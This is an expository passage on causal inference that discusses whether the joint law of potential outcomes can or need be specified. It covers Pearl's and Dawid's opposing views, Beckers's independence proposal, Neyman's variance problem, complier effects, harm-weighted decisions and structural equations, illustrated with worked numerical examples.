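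Stating which joint law was chosen doesn't justify the choice. If an expert arrived at a PN of 40% by picking a correlation of 0.5, a judge would want to know why the expert hadn't picked 0.1 or −0.2. Trying a few joint laws also doesn't show the full range of possible answers, whereas bounds do. Normalisation is most useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the joint law, and for working out what follows from a particular joint law when there is an independent reason to favour it.

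### Determinism and response variables

Such a reason might come from a view about chance. Pearl prefers what he calls "Laplace's quasi-deterministic conception of causality", according to which outcomes seem random only because we don't know all their causes. If a model gives recovery a 70% probability, he assumes that adding the missing causes would turn the model into an SCM, in which the causes determine whether each patient recovers.

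When nobody knows what the missing causes are, Pearl represents them with a *response variable*. For the graph $T \to Y$ it has four values, one for each way that recovery can depend on treatment:

| Response variable | Rule | Kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $Y = T$ | helped |
| 1 | $Y = 1 - T$ | harmed |
| 2 | $Y = 0$ | never recovers |
| 3 | $Y = 1$ | always recovers |

On this view, each patient is of one kind before treatment begins, and the joint law gives how common each kind is. The probability of necessity has a definite value, but we don't know which model is true, so we can only use the trial to bound it between 29% and 71%.

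Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that Pearl has no satisfactory account of what a response variable stands for. Sometimes Pearl treats it as standing for something real, as in a passage Beckers quotes where Tian and Pearl say that the unobserved variables include each person's physiology, previous history and mental attitude. Elsewhere, Pearl allows that the variable may merely identify the person, as a name would. But a name doesn't cause recovery, and the first reading requires us to assume that some set of real characteristics would let us predict every outcome without error.

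The statistician Philip Dawid has long rejected that assumption. In a passage quoted in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024), he and Stephen Senn add that potential outcomes would be problematic even in a deterministic universe, because it would still be difficult to account for conditions that arise after treatment. For instance, if a patient's recovery partly depends on whether they catch an infection next week, the patient's state today does not determine the outcome.

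Beckers goes further and argues that a model with only real variables may be impossible to make deterministic even if the underlying world is deterministic. Suppose a physical system has six possible states, none of which divides into finer ones, and $Y$ records which state it is in. Let $Z$ be 1 if the system is in state 6 and 0 otherwise. $Z$ stands for a real property, but if $Z=0$, $Y$ could have any of five values. To make the model deterministic while keeping $Z$, we would have to add a variable $W$ that distinguishes those five states.

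Beckers requires the variables in a model to be separable, so that every combination of their values describes a distinct possible situation. $W$ would therefore have to take different values when $Z=1$ as well. That would divide state 6 into several states, which we have assumed is impossible.

Beckers argues that replacing $Z$ with the six-state variable helps only if we have an independent way of telling which variables are the right ones. In much of science we don't, and nobody has decided how a term like "inflation" or "civil war" maps onto microscopic facts. The example shows that a model can be indeterministic because of how we describe the world, but it doesn't establish this for models of recovery from an illness. In medicine there is often an obvious finer variable to look for, such as disease severity.

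### Beckers's argument for independence

Dawid concluded that counterfactuals have no meaning where determinism fails. Beckers wants to keep counterfactuals without using response variables. He considers models in which every variable is real and which are *causally complete*, meaning that they include every cause of the outcome. If chance remains in such a model, it is not due to a cause we have overlooked.

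Suppose that treatment were the only cause of recovery in the trial, and the rest were chance. For a patient who took the drug, $Y_1$ describes something that happened, while $Y_0$ corresponds only to an untested 50% chance of recovery. Any correlation between $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ would need some basis, such as a shared cause, and a complete model contains none. Beckers therefore makes the potential outcomes independent, so PN is exactly 50%. He calls this independence an artificial feature of the representation, meant to keep the unrealised outcome from making any difference, rather than a further fact about the patient.

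If there are other causes $U$, the outcomes are independent only given those causes, and

$$\text{PN} = \sum_u P(U=u \mid T=1, Y=1)\; P(Y=0 \mid T=0, U=u).$$

We use what happened to update our beliefs about the causes, as in Pearl's abduction step, and then draw the outcome again at random. The earlier figures of 50%, 44% and 56% now correspond to different hypotheses about what the causes are: treatment alone, treatment and age, or treatment and the marker. If a real severity score determines who recovers, the formula gives 29%, and Beckers agrees with Pearl.

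Galhotra and Halpern reached the same position in a different way in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024). They keep response variables but assume that the rules for different settings of a variable's causes are independent. The probability of each kind of patient is then a product of two probabilities from the causal graphical model. In the trial, this gives the same four shares as the model with independent outcomes. Beckers proves that this proposal and his own always agree.

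They also agree about PN with the theory in Beckers's earlier paper, which has no variables for unrealised outcomes. It keeps the observed result for the treatment the patient received and leaves the probabilities for the other treatment unchanged. The theories differ only on more complicated questions. For an untreated patient who stayed ill, we might ask for the probability that "would have recovered with the drug" and "would not have recovered with the drug" are both true. The newer theory gives zero. The earlier one gives $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$, because it treats them as separate statements about what the drug might have done.

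According to Beckers, others have arrived at similar assumptions. Dawid himself suggested independence in 2000 for models that include all relevant causes, and did so again, with Monica Musio, in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. Robins and Greenland also proposed a version in 2000. Beckers takes an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil, who imagine a game of Russian roulette with a choice of two guns, one with six chambers and one with seven, each holding a single bullet. Somebody spins the six-chamber gun, fires and dies. If the spins are independent, the probability that they would have survived with the other gun is 6/7. If we instead assume monotonicity, so that anyone whom the seven-chamber gun would kill would also die with the six-chamber gun, the probability is 1/7.

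Independence is convincing here because we understand the mechanism: how one cylinder would stop has nothing to do with how the other did. In the $10,000 bet on a coin toss, the outcomes are dependent, since losing with heads means that you would certainly have won with tails. A model that contained only your guess and the payoff, and assumed independence, would give you only a 50% chance of having won. Beckers can reply that such a model is incomplete because the coin also affects the payoff. That is correct, but it shows how much the answer depends on completeness, since leaving out one cause changes it from 100% to 50%, and no experiment on guesses and payoffs alone would reveal the omission.

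Beckers acknowledges that completeness may be very hard to establish in practice. His best cases are systems that people have built, such as computer programs and some manufacturing processes. A patient's recovery is very different from these. His theory also requires each variable to be independent of those it doesn't affect, given its direct causes, and he shows that this can fail. Suppose $Y$ and $A$ both copy a number $X$ between 1 and 100. If the model records only whether $X$ is above 40, then $A$ still predicts $Y$ perfectly, although neither causes the other. Beckers doesn't claim to know how to extend the theory to such cases.

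De Lara's theorem rules out independence between the potential outcomes at all doses when the dose can take any value in a range. Beckers's construction assigns a separate independent variable to each setting of the causes, so it would need some modification to apply to a trial like Alice's.

Dawid could also question what the counterfactual adds. The last factor in Beckers's formula is the chance that a patient with causes $u$ stays ill without the drug. That chance comes from a marginal law, as does everything needed to update our beliefs about $u$. If the model is complete, we can therefore calculate PN without using the joint law of a patient's two outcomes. Beckers would see this as an advantage, because it makes a singular question answerable. Dawid could accept the same number as a prediction for an untreated patient with the same causes, but still deny that it describes what would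 have happened to this patient.

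## The case for leaving counterfactuals underspecified in general causation

Anyone who wants a single probability that the drug cured a particular patient has to assume something about the joint law. A health service deciding whether to pay for the drug asks a different question, and may lose nothing by leaving the joint law open. De Lara calls the underspecification of potential-outcome models and causal graphical models "arguably a strength in some cases", because it spares researchers who study general causation from making superfluous assumptions. He credits the idea to Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, and to Richardson and Robins. The argument has three premises:

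1. Questions about general causation depend only on marginal laws.
2. No data can decide between couplings of the same marginal laws.
3. An assumption that nobody can test, and that cannot change the right answer, adds nothing but risk.

If all three claims are true, a researcher who wants to know whether a treatment works should not specify a joint law. The claim about data is the hardest to dispute, because every coupling of the marginal laws is compatible with both a perfect trial and conditional ignorability.

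*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates the argument with a headache. Let $Y$ be the logarithm of the headache's duration. $Y$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu_1$ if the sufferer takes aspirin and $\mu_0$ otherwise, and with variance $\sigma^2$ in both cases. Like Ann, the sufferer needs only these two distributions to decide whether to take aspirin, however much they dislike a headache of a given length.

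Now suppose that each person has a pair of outcomes with correlation $\rho$. The variance of the individual effects is then $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. For somebody who took aspirin and had the outcome $y$, the expected effect is

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid T=1, Y=y] = (1-\rho)y + \rho\mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

Suppose a typical headache lasts 20 minutes with aspirin and 55 minutes without it ($\mu_1 = 3$ and $\mu_0 = 4$, in log minutes), and one person who took aspirin had a headache that lasted 33 minutes ($y = 3.5$). Without aspirin, that headache would have lasted 90 minutes if $\rho = 1$, but 33 minutes if $\rho = -1$. No study can determine $\rho$, but the decision about whether to take aspirin is the same for every value of $\rho$.

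Dawid calls inferences that need only the marginal laws of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ "sheep" and all others "goats". The average of each person's ratio $Y_1/Y_0$ is a goat, though it can look like the same kind of quantity as the difference between the average outcomes, which is a sheep. A fully specified model produces a value for both, and its user may not notice that an equally well-supported model would give a different value for the goat.

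### How a convenient equation can spoil a general answer

A structural equation can also give wrong answers about general causation if its form doesn't fit the marginal distributions. Suppose a health score is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without treatment, and mean 1 and standard deviation 3 with treatment. A score below −2 means a medical emergency. After a large trial with arms of equal size, an analyst fits the additive equation $Y := h(T) + U$ with normal noise.

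The equation gets both averages right. But the same noise has to serve for both arms, so its fitted variance is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. This distorts the shares of patients who have an emergency:

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Share implied by the additive equation | 18.6% | 9.0% |

According to the equation, the treatment halves the number of emergencies, but it actually multiplies them by seven. Changing $h$ would not help, because $h$ shifts the two distributions without changing their spread. De Lara warns that common equation forms, such as linear and additive ones, can therefore give inaccurate answers to observational and interventional questions as well as counterfactual ones.

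A plot of the two arms would have exposed this mistake. The mistake also comes from the additive equation's form, not from the joint law it implies. The equation $Y := G(U \mid T)$, built from the quantiles of each arm, also preserves ranks, yet it fits both arms exactly. De Lara's normalisation procedure likewise estimates the marginal laws before anyone chooses a joint law, so the choice can't distort them. A surplus assumption therefore does no damage to general conclusions if analysts keep it separate from the marginal laws, though it doesn't support those conclusions either.

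### Dawid's stronger view

A researcher can leave the joint distribution of potential outcomes unspecified without taking a view on whether one exists. Even a researcher who believes that every patient has a definite pair of potential outcomes can leave the pair's distribution open. The single-world model of Richardson and Robins suits such a researcher because it defines counterfactuals but assumes only what experiments could in principle test.

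According to Beckers, Dawid holds the stronger view that counterfactuals are meaningless where no real variables would make the model deterministic. On this view, there is often no joint law to specify. The premises above don't support this view, because they concern what researchers need and can test, not what exists.

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* sets out Dawid's alternative, which has a single outcome $Y$ whose distribution may depend on the *regime*, the circumstances in which treatment comes about. A *regime indicator* $F_T$ labels the regimes. If $F_T = 1$, somebody gives every patient the drug. If $F_T = 0$, nobody gets it. If $F_T = \varnothing$, treatment is decided as usual, for example by the hospital's doctors. The indicator has no probability distribution and only specifies which distribution the other variables follow.

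For the hospital where doctors' choices depend on age $X$, two conditions connect the regimes:

$$X \perp F_T, \qquad Y \perp F_T \mid (X, T).$$

The first says that the mix of ages is the same in every regime. The second says that patients of the same age who get the same treatment are equally likely to recover whether a doctor chose the treatment or somebody imposed it. It follows that

$$P(Y=1 \mid F_T=1) = \sum_x P(X=x \mid F_T=\varnothing)\, P(Y=1 \mid X=x,\, T=1,\, F_T=\varnothing),$$

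which gives the same 70% as the formula based on ignorability. Nothing in the calculation corresponds to a correlation between $Y_1$ and $Y_0$. Dawid accordingly describes Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference as one that the potential-outcomes approach creates for itself. He calls the inability to express such things as the variance of individual effects "a strength, not a weakness".

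Dawid also shows how to avoid some assumptions about pairs of potential outcomes. Trials often recruit people who are unlike the patients who will later use the drug. If the drug changed everybody's outcome by the same amount, its average effect in the trial would apply to any patient, but this is an assumption about the joint distribution of outcomes with and without the drug. Dawid assumes instead that a patient's expected outcome differs from the trial average by the same amount with and without the drug. That difference cancels when one expected outcome is subtracted from the other, so the trial's average effect applies to the patient.

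In a comment printed alongside Dawid's 2000 paper, James Robins and Sander Greenland objected that he had focused too narrowly on randomised experiments in which everybody complies. Dawid's later work covers observational data and strategies by which doctors adjust treatment over time, such as giving a second dose only if the fever persists after the first. He assumes that each new observation, given the patient's history, has the same distribution under the strategy as in the existing records. He can then predict the strategy's results from those records, using a formula that Robins derived from potential outcomes in 1986.

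### Pearl's reply

In his reply in the same issue, *Comment* (2000), Pearl argues that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as scientific laws. Ohm's law, for instance, implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once.

Dawid warned that conclusions may be sensitive to counterfactual assumptions that nobody can check. Pearl calls the warning "either empty or self-contradictory". He argues that a wrong assumption is harmless if the conclusions have no practical consequences, and that if they do, people can test the assumption by observing whether their decisions turn out well.

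The second half of this dilemma fails for some singular questions. A court's finding on whether a drug caused an injury determines who pays, but later events may never show whether the finding was right. The first half is close to an argument for underspecification, because there is no reason to assume a joint law that has no consequences for the question at hand, although assuming one may be harmless.

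Pearl does propose a test for one supposedly untestable counterfactual quantity, the probability that aspirin cured a headache. He interprets it as a prediction about the next headache of someone who has already recovered after taking aspirin. Researchers could follow people through a series of headaches, with and without aspirin, and see whether those who recovered after taking it are more likely than others to benefit from it next time.

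To apply the test to the invented trial, suppose that the illness recurs. If every patient keeps the same severity score, about 71% of those who recover with the drug will recover without it next time. If patients instead keep the same pair of independent outcomes, 50% will, so the experiment can distinguish these two joint laws. But if each patient gets a fresh severity score every time the illness returns, 50% will recover without the drug next time, even though the probability that they would have recovered without it the first time was about 71%. Pearl acknowledges that his test requires people's characteristics to stay the same, and says that researchers can in principle check this. Where the assumption fails, the experiment supports only a prediction about future treatment, which Dawid could make by treating the earlier result as a covariate.

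Pearl also argues that most practical decisions respond to observations that the decision could change, such as a patient's symptoms, and that Dawid's approach can't handle such decisions without detailed data on how things develop over time. Dawid's treatment of strategies like the one with the second dose answers part of this objection, but it does need that data.

These arguments stem from a disagreement about method. Pearl distinguishes pragmatic empiricists, who insist on testable questions but allow any theory that helps to answer them, from dogmatic ones, who want every term in a theory to be testable. He compares Dawid's policy to banning division in order to prevent division by zero. He adds that people could have derived the main results in causal inference without counterfactuals, but didn't.

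Pearl's list of successes is a good defence of counterfactual language, but not of specifying a joint law. The list includes *propensity scores*, which summarise covariates by the probability of treatment they imply. Rosenbaum and Rubin used potential outcomes to develop them, without having to say how one person's outcomes under different treatments are related.

Pearl and Dawid resumed the debate two decades later. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) describes Dawid's framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs. Dawid replied, in a response also titled *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, that Pearl's attachment to graphs without regime indicators had led him to misunderstand the proposal. Others still question counterfactual definitions. *Treatment effect* (2026), for example, reexamines what a treatment effect is.

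### The uncertainty of an average effect

Neyman's old problem appears to be a counterexample to the claim that general questions need only marginal laws. Suppose that a trial has 100 patients, of whom 50, chosen by lot, get the drug. Outcomes have a variance of 1 with the drug and 1 without it, and $r$ is the correlation between a patient's two outcomes. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if patient $i$ gets the drug and 0 otherwise. The difference between the averages of the two arms is

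$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_i Z_i Y_{1i} - \frac{1}{50}\sum_i (1-Z_i) Y_{0i} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_i Z_i (Y_{1i} + Y_{0i}) - \frac{1}{50}\sum_i Y_{0i}.$$

The last term is the same whoever gets the drug. The lottery therefore affects the estimate only through the treated patients' average of $Y_1 + Y_0$, a sum whose variance across patients is $2(1+r)$. Drawing half of a finite group without replacement halves the variance of the average, so the estimate has the variance

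$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2(1+r)}{50} = \frac{1+r}{50}.$$

This variance lies between 0, when $r=-1$, and 0.04, when $r=1$. At the lower end, every patient's two outcomes add up to the same total, so the estimate is the same whichever patients get the drug. The standard remedy is to add the variances of the two averages, $1/50 + 1/50$, which gives the upper value. The resulting margin of error may be too wide, but the unknown correlation can't make it too narrow.

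If the hypothetical trial had only 50 patients in each arm, the true standard error could be anywhere from about 4 to 9 percentage points, while the standard formula would give just under 10. A researcher who reported the standard figure could therefore considerably overstate the uncertainty.

The joint law matters here only if the researcher wants the average effect among these 100 patients. Suppose instead that they are a random sample and the target is the average effect in a large population. We then have to add the uncertainty from who happened to enter the trial. Individual effects have a variance of $2(1-r)$, so their average over 100 patients has a variance of $(1-r)/50$. The total is

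$$\frac{1+r}{50} + \frac{1-r}{50} = 0.04,$$

and $r$ has cancelled. For the population, the standard formula is exactly right whatever the joint law is. For the participants, the joint law does affect the precision of the answer, but researchers can use an upper bound and don't have to assume a value for $r$.

Dawid is harsher on Neyman's 1935 paper, which set off the quarrel with Fisher. The paper analysed the F-test, a standard test for differences between treatments. According to that analysis, as others later corrected it, the test's validity in some experimental designs depends on whether each treatment has the same effect on every plot. No observation could settle that, so Dawid classes the analysis as a "goat", his term for one that relies on untestable assumptions. He also doubts the common reading of Fisher's side, because he finds no clear commitment to potential outcomes in Fisher's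 remarks.

### Patients who follow the prescription

When patients don't always comply, researchers often report an effect that depends on two hypothetical choices. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug at random. Of the patients with a prescription, 60% take the drug and 58% recover. Of the others, 20% take it anyway and 50% recover. Prescribing raises recovery by 8 points and drug-taking by 40 points, so the standard formula gives an effect on compliers of $0.08/0.4$, or 20 points.

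Knowing whether somebody is a complier requires knowing what they would do both with and without a prescription. Wu and Wang therefore classify effects on such groups as requiring a joint law. The Fréchet bounds apply to drug-taking as well as recovery, and they put the share of compliers between 40% and 60%. The share of *defiers*, who would take the drug only if a doctor did not prescribe it, is then between 0% and 20%. The formula relies on there being no defiers, which is a cross-world assumption.

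If 10% of patients are defiers and 50% are compliers, the effect of prescribing combines the drug's effects on the two groups, $\tau_C$ on compliers and $\tau_D$ on defiers:

$$0.08 = 0.5\,\tau_C - 0.1\,\tau_D.$$

The drug's effect on compliers would be 28 points if it raised defiers' recovery rate by 60 points, but only 8 points if it lowered defiers' rate by 40 points.

Sometimes the design of a study rules out defiers. If patients can get the drug only with a prescription, nobody takes it without one, and the compliers are those who take it when a doctor prescribes it. The marginal distributions of drug-taking with and without a prescription then determine the joint distribution.

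Researchers can ask about the average effect on all patients, which depends only on marginal distributions. Charles Manski introduced bounds on this effect in 1990 that can be calculated from the data, and Balke and Pearl later tightened them. They assumed that drug-taking and recovery are deterministic once hidden factors are included, but Dawid showed in 2003 that the bounds don't require determinism. Pearl had pointed out that the most extreme cases within the bounds consist of deterministic compliers and defiers, and concluded that even a sceptic cannot escape counterfactuals. Yet a range of probabilities can have endpoints of 0 and 1 even if no real patient is that predictable. Pearl himself suggests that sceptics could treat the deterministic models as limits of ordinary probabilistic ones.

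A further option is to keep the formula and change the assumption. Dawid supposes that hidden factors $U$ may affect recovery but do not alter the drug's average effect:

$$E[Y \mid T, U, F_T] = W + \beta T,$$

where $W$ depends only on $U$. If the prescription is independent of $U$ and affects recovery only through the drug, dividing 8 by 40 gives $\beta$, the effect on the average patient. This is an assumption about averages and not about pairs, but it is a strong one. It would be false if sicker patients gained more from the drug and were also more determined to get it.

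If a group that nobody can identify counts as a subject of general causation, the effect on compliers is an exception to the claim that general questions need only marginal laws. It is less clear how often anyone needs to know this effect for its own sake. A health service can't give the drug only to compliers, because it doesn't know who they are. If its policy is to prescribe the drug and let patients decide whether to take it, the effect of prescribing is more useful to know.

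### Decisions that give extra weight to harm

In Dawid's account, a decision-maker's loss depends on the outcome. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* mentions that the loss can also depend on the action, as when somebody chooses whether to carry an umbrella, but sets such problems aside. In both cases, the loss doesn't depend on what would have happened if the decision-maker had acted differently. People who think it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one may want the loss to depend on that too.

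According to Beckers, the debate between Pearl's side and Dawid's revived in 2023 with papers by Mueller and Pearl and by Dawid and Senn. De Lara cites Mueller and Pearl, and Sarvet and Stensrud, on using counterfactuals to define harm. Wu and Wang illustrate the issue with two subgroups. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in both, but it kills nobody in the first and 30% of patients in the second.

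Let $h$ be the share of patients whom the treatment kills. Suppose that a doctor counts each of these deaths as $1+w$ deaths, where $w$ is the extra weight given to harm. The net value of treating is then

$$(0.2 + h) - (1+w)h = 0.2 - wh.$$

With no extra weight, $h$ drops out and the doctor treats both subgroups. With $w=1$, the value is 0.2 in the first subgroup and −0.1 in the second, so the doctor treats only the first. Both subgroups have the same marginal laws, so those laws can't be the basis for treating them differently.

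Giving extra weight to causing death can lead to more deaths overall. If the doctor withholds treatment from 100 patients in the second subgroup, 60 will die instead of 40. None of the patients knows whether the treatment would save or kill them, so each has a better chance of survival with it. Which option the extra weight favours also depends on which one counts as the default. If the treatment were already standard, stopping it would kill 50% of patients and save 30%, so the extra weight would favour continuing it.

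A defender can answer that medicine does distinguish between causing a death and failing to prevent one, and that the default is usually clear. Statistics can't resolve this ethical disagreement. But at least for decisions, the claim that general questions need only marginal laws now depends on the decision-maker caring only about outcomes.

Even someone who gives extra weight to harm may not need to know the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. In the invented trial, the drug raises recovery by 20 points and harms at most 30% of patients, so if the extra weight is below two thirds, giving the drug is worthwhile under any joint distribution consistent with the trial.

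Evidence of harm can also be useful to somebody who gives harm no extra weight. At the second hospital from earlier, the drug harms at least 10% of all patients. Under the doctors' choices, 80% of patients recover (90% of those they treat and 70% of the others), compared with 70% if everybody gets the drug. A manager can compare these policies using marginal laws alone, with the doctor's intended treatment as a covariate. This fits Wu and Wang's view that rates of benefit and harm need not improve a decision if the question can be expressed in terms of marginal laws.

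The joint law would be more useful for planning research. In Wu and Wang's second subgroup, a perfect test for the patients whom the treatment kills would raise survival from 60% to 90%, while in the first subgroup no test could raise it above 60%. Dawid could object that these limits assume each patient's outcome under both options is fixed in advance. In practice, researchers would recognise a useful test by finding a group that does worse with the treatment than without it, which requires only the marginal laws.

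### Structural equations as working tools

Researchers who never ask counterfactual questions still write down structural equations, and each fully specified set of equations implies a joint distribution over potential outcomes. This practice would be hard to defend if assumptions about that distribution added only risk.

Simulation is the simplest case. Suppose a statistician wants to check whether adjusting for age recovers the drug's average effect from hospital records. A program generates an age, a treatment and an outcome for each artificial patient. To compute the outcome, it might use a single severity score per patient or a separate random number for each treatment. These two rules imply different joint laws for the potential outcomes, but they produce records with the same distribution because each artificial patient gets only one treatment. As De Lara says, the form of the equations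 doesn't fundamentally matter for this purpose.

The choice of equation does matter if the program also uses the outcome under the other treatment. A statistician who uses simulated data to test a method for finding harmed patients chooses an equation that determines which patients are harmed. The choice also matters in a simulation that repeatedly divides the same 100 patients between two arms. With additive noise, $r$ is 1 and the standard formula for the uncertainty is exactly right, but with other equations the formula would overstate the uncertainty.

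Researchers also use additive equations to infer the direction of a causal arrow from observational data. Suppose that a dose $T$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, that $U$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of $T$, and that $Y := T + U$. At every dose, $Y$ is equally likely to be $T$ or $T + 1$, so its spread is constant. But the spread of $T$ varies with $Y$, since $T$ must be 0 if $Y = 0$ and can be 0 or 1 if $Y = 1$. So no additive equation with independent noise can produce $T$ from $Y$. Anyone who assumes that the true arrow admits such an equation can conclude that it runs from $T$ to $Y$.

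The conclusion here depends on the additive assumption, but the method uses only what that assumption implies about the distribution of $Y$ at each dose. We could replace $U$ with $1-U$ at a dose of 2 and get the same data and the same arrow but a different joint law. De Lara notes that Peters and colleagues, who developed one such method in 2014, say clearly that their additive assumption does not justify counterfactual conclusions.
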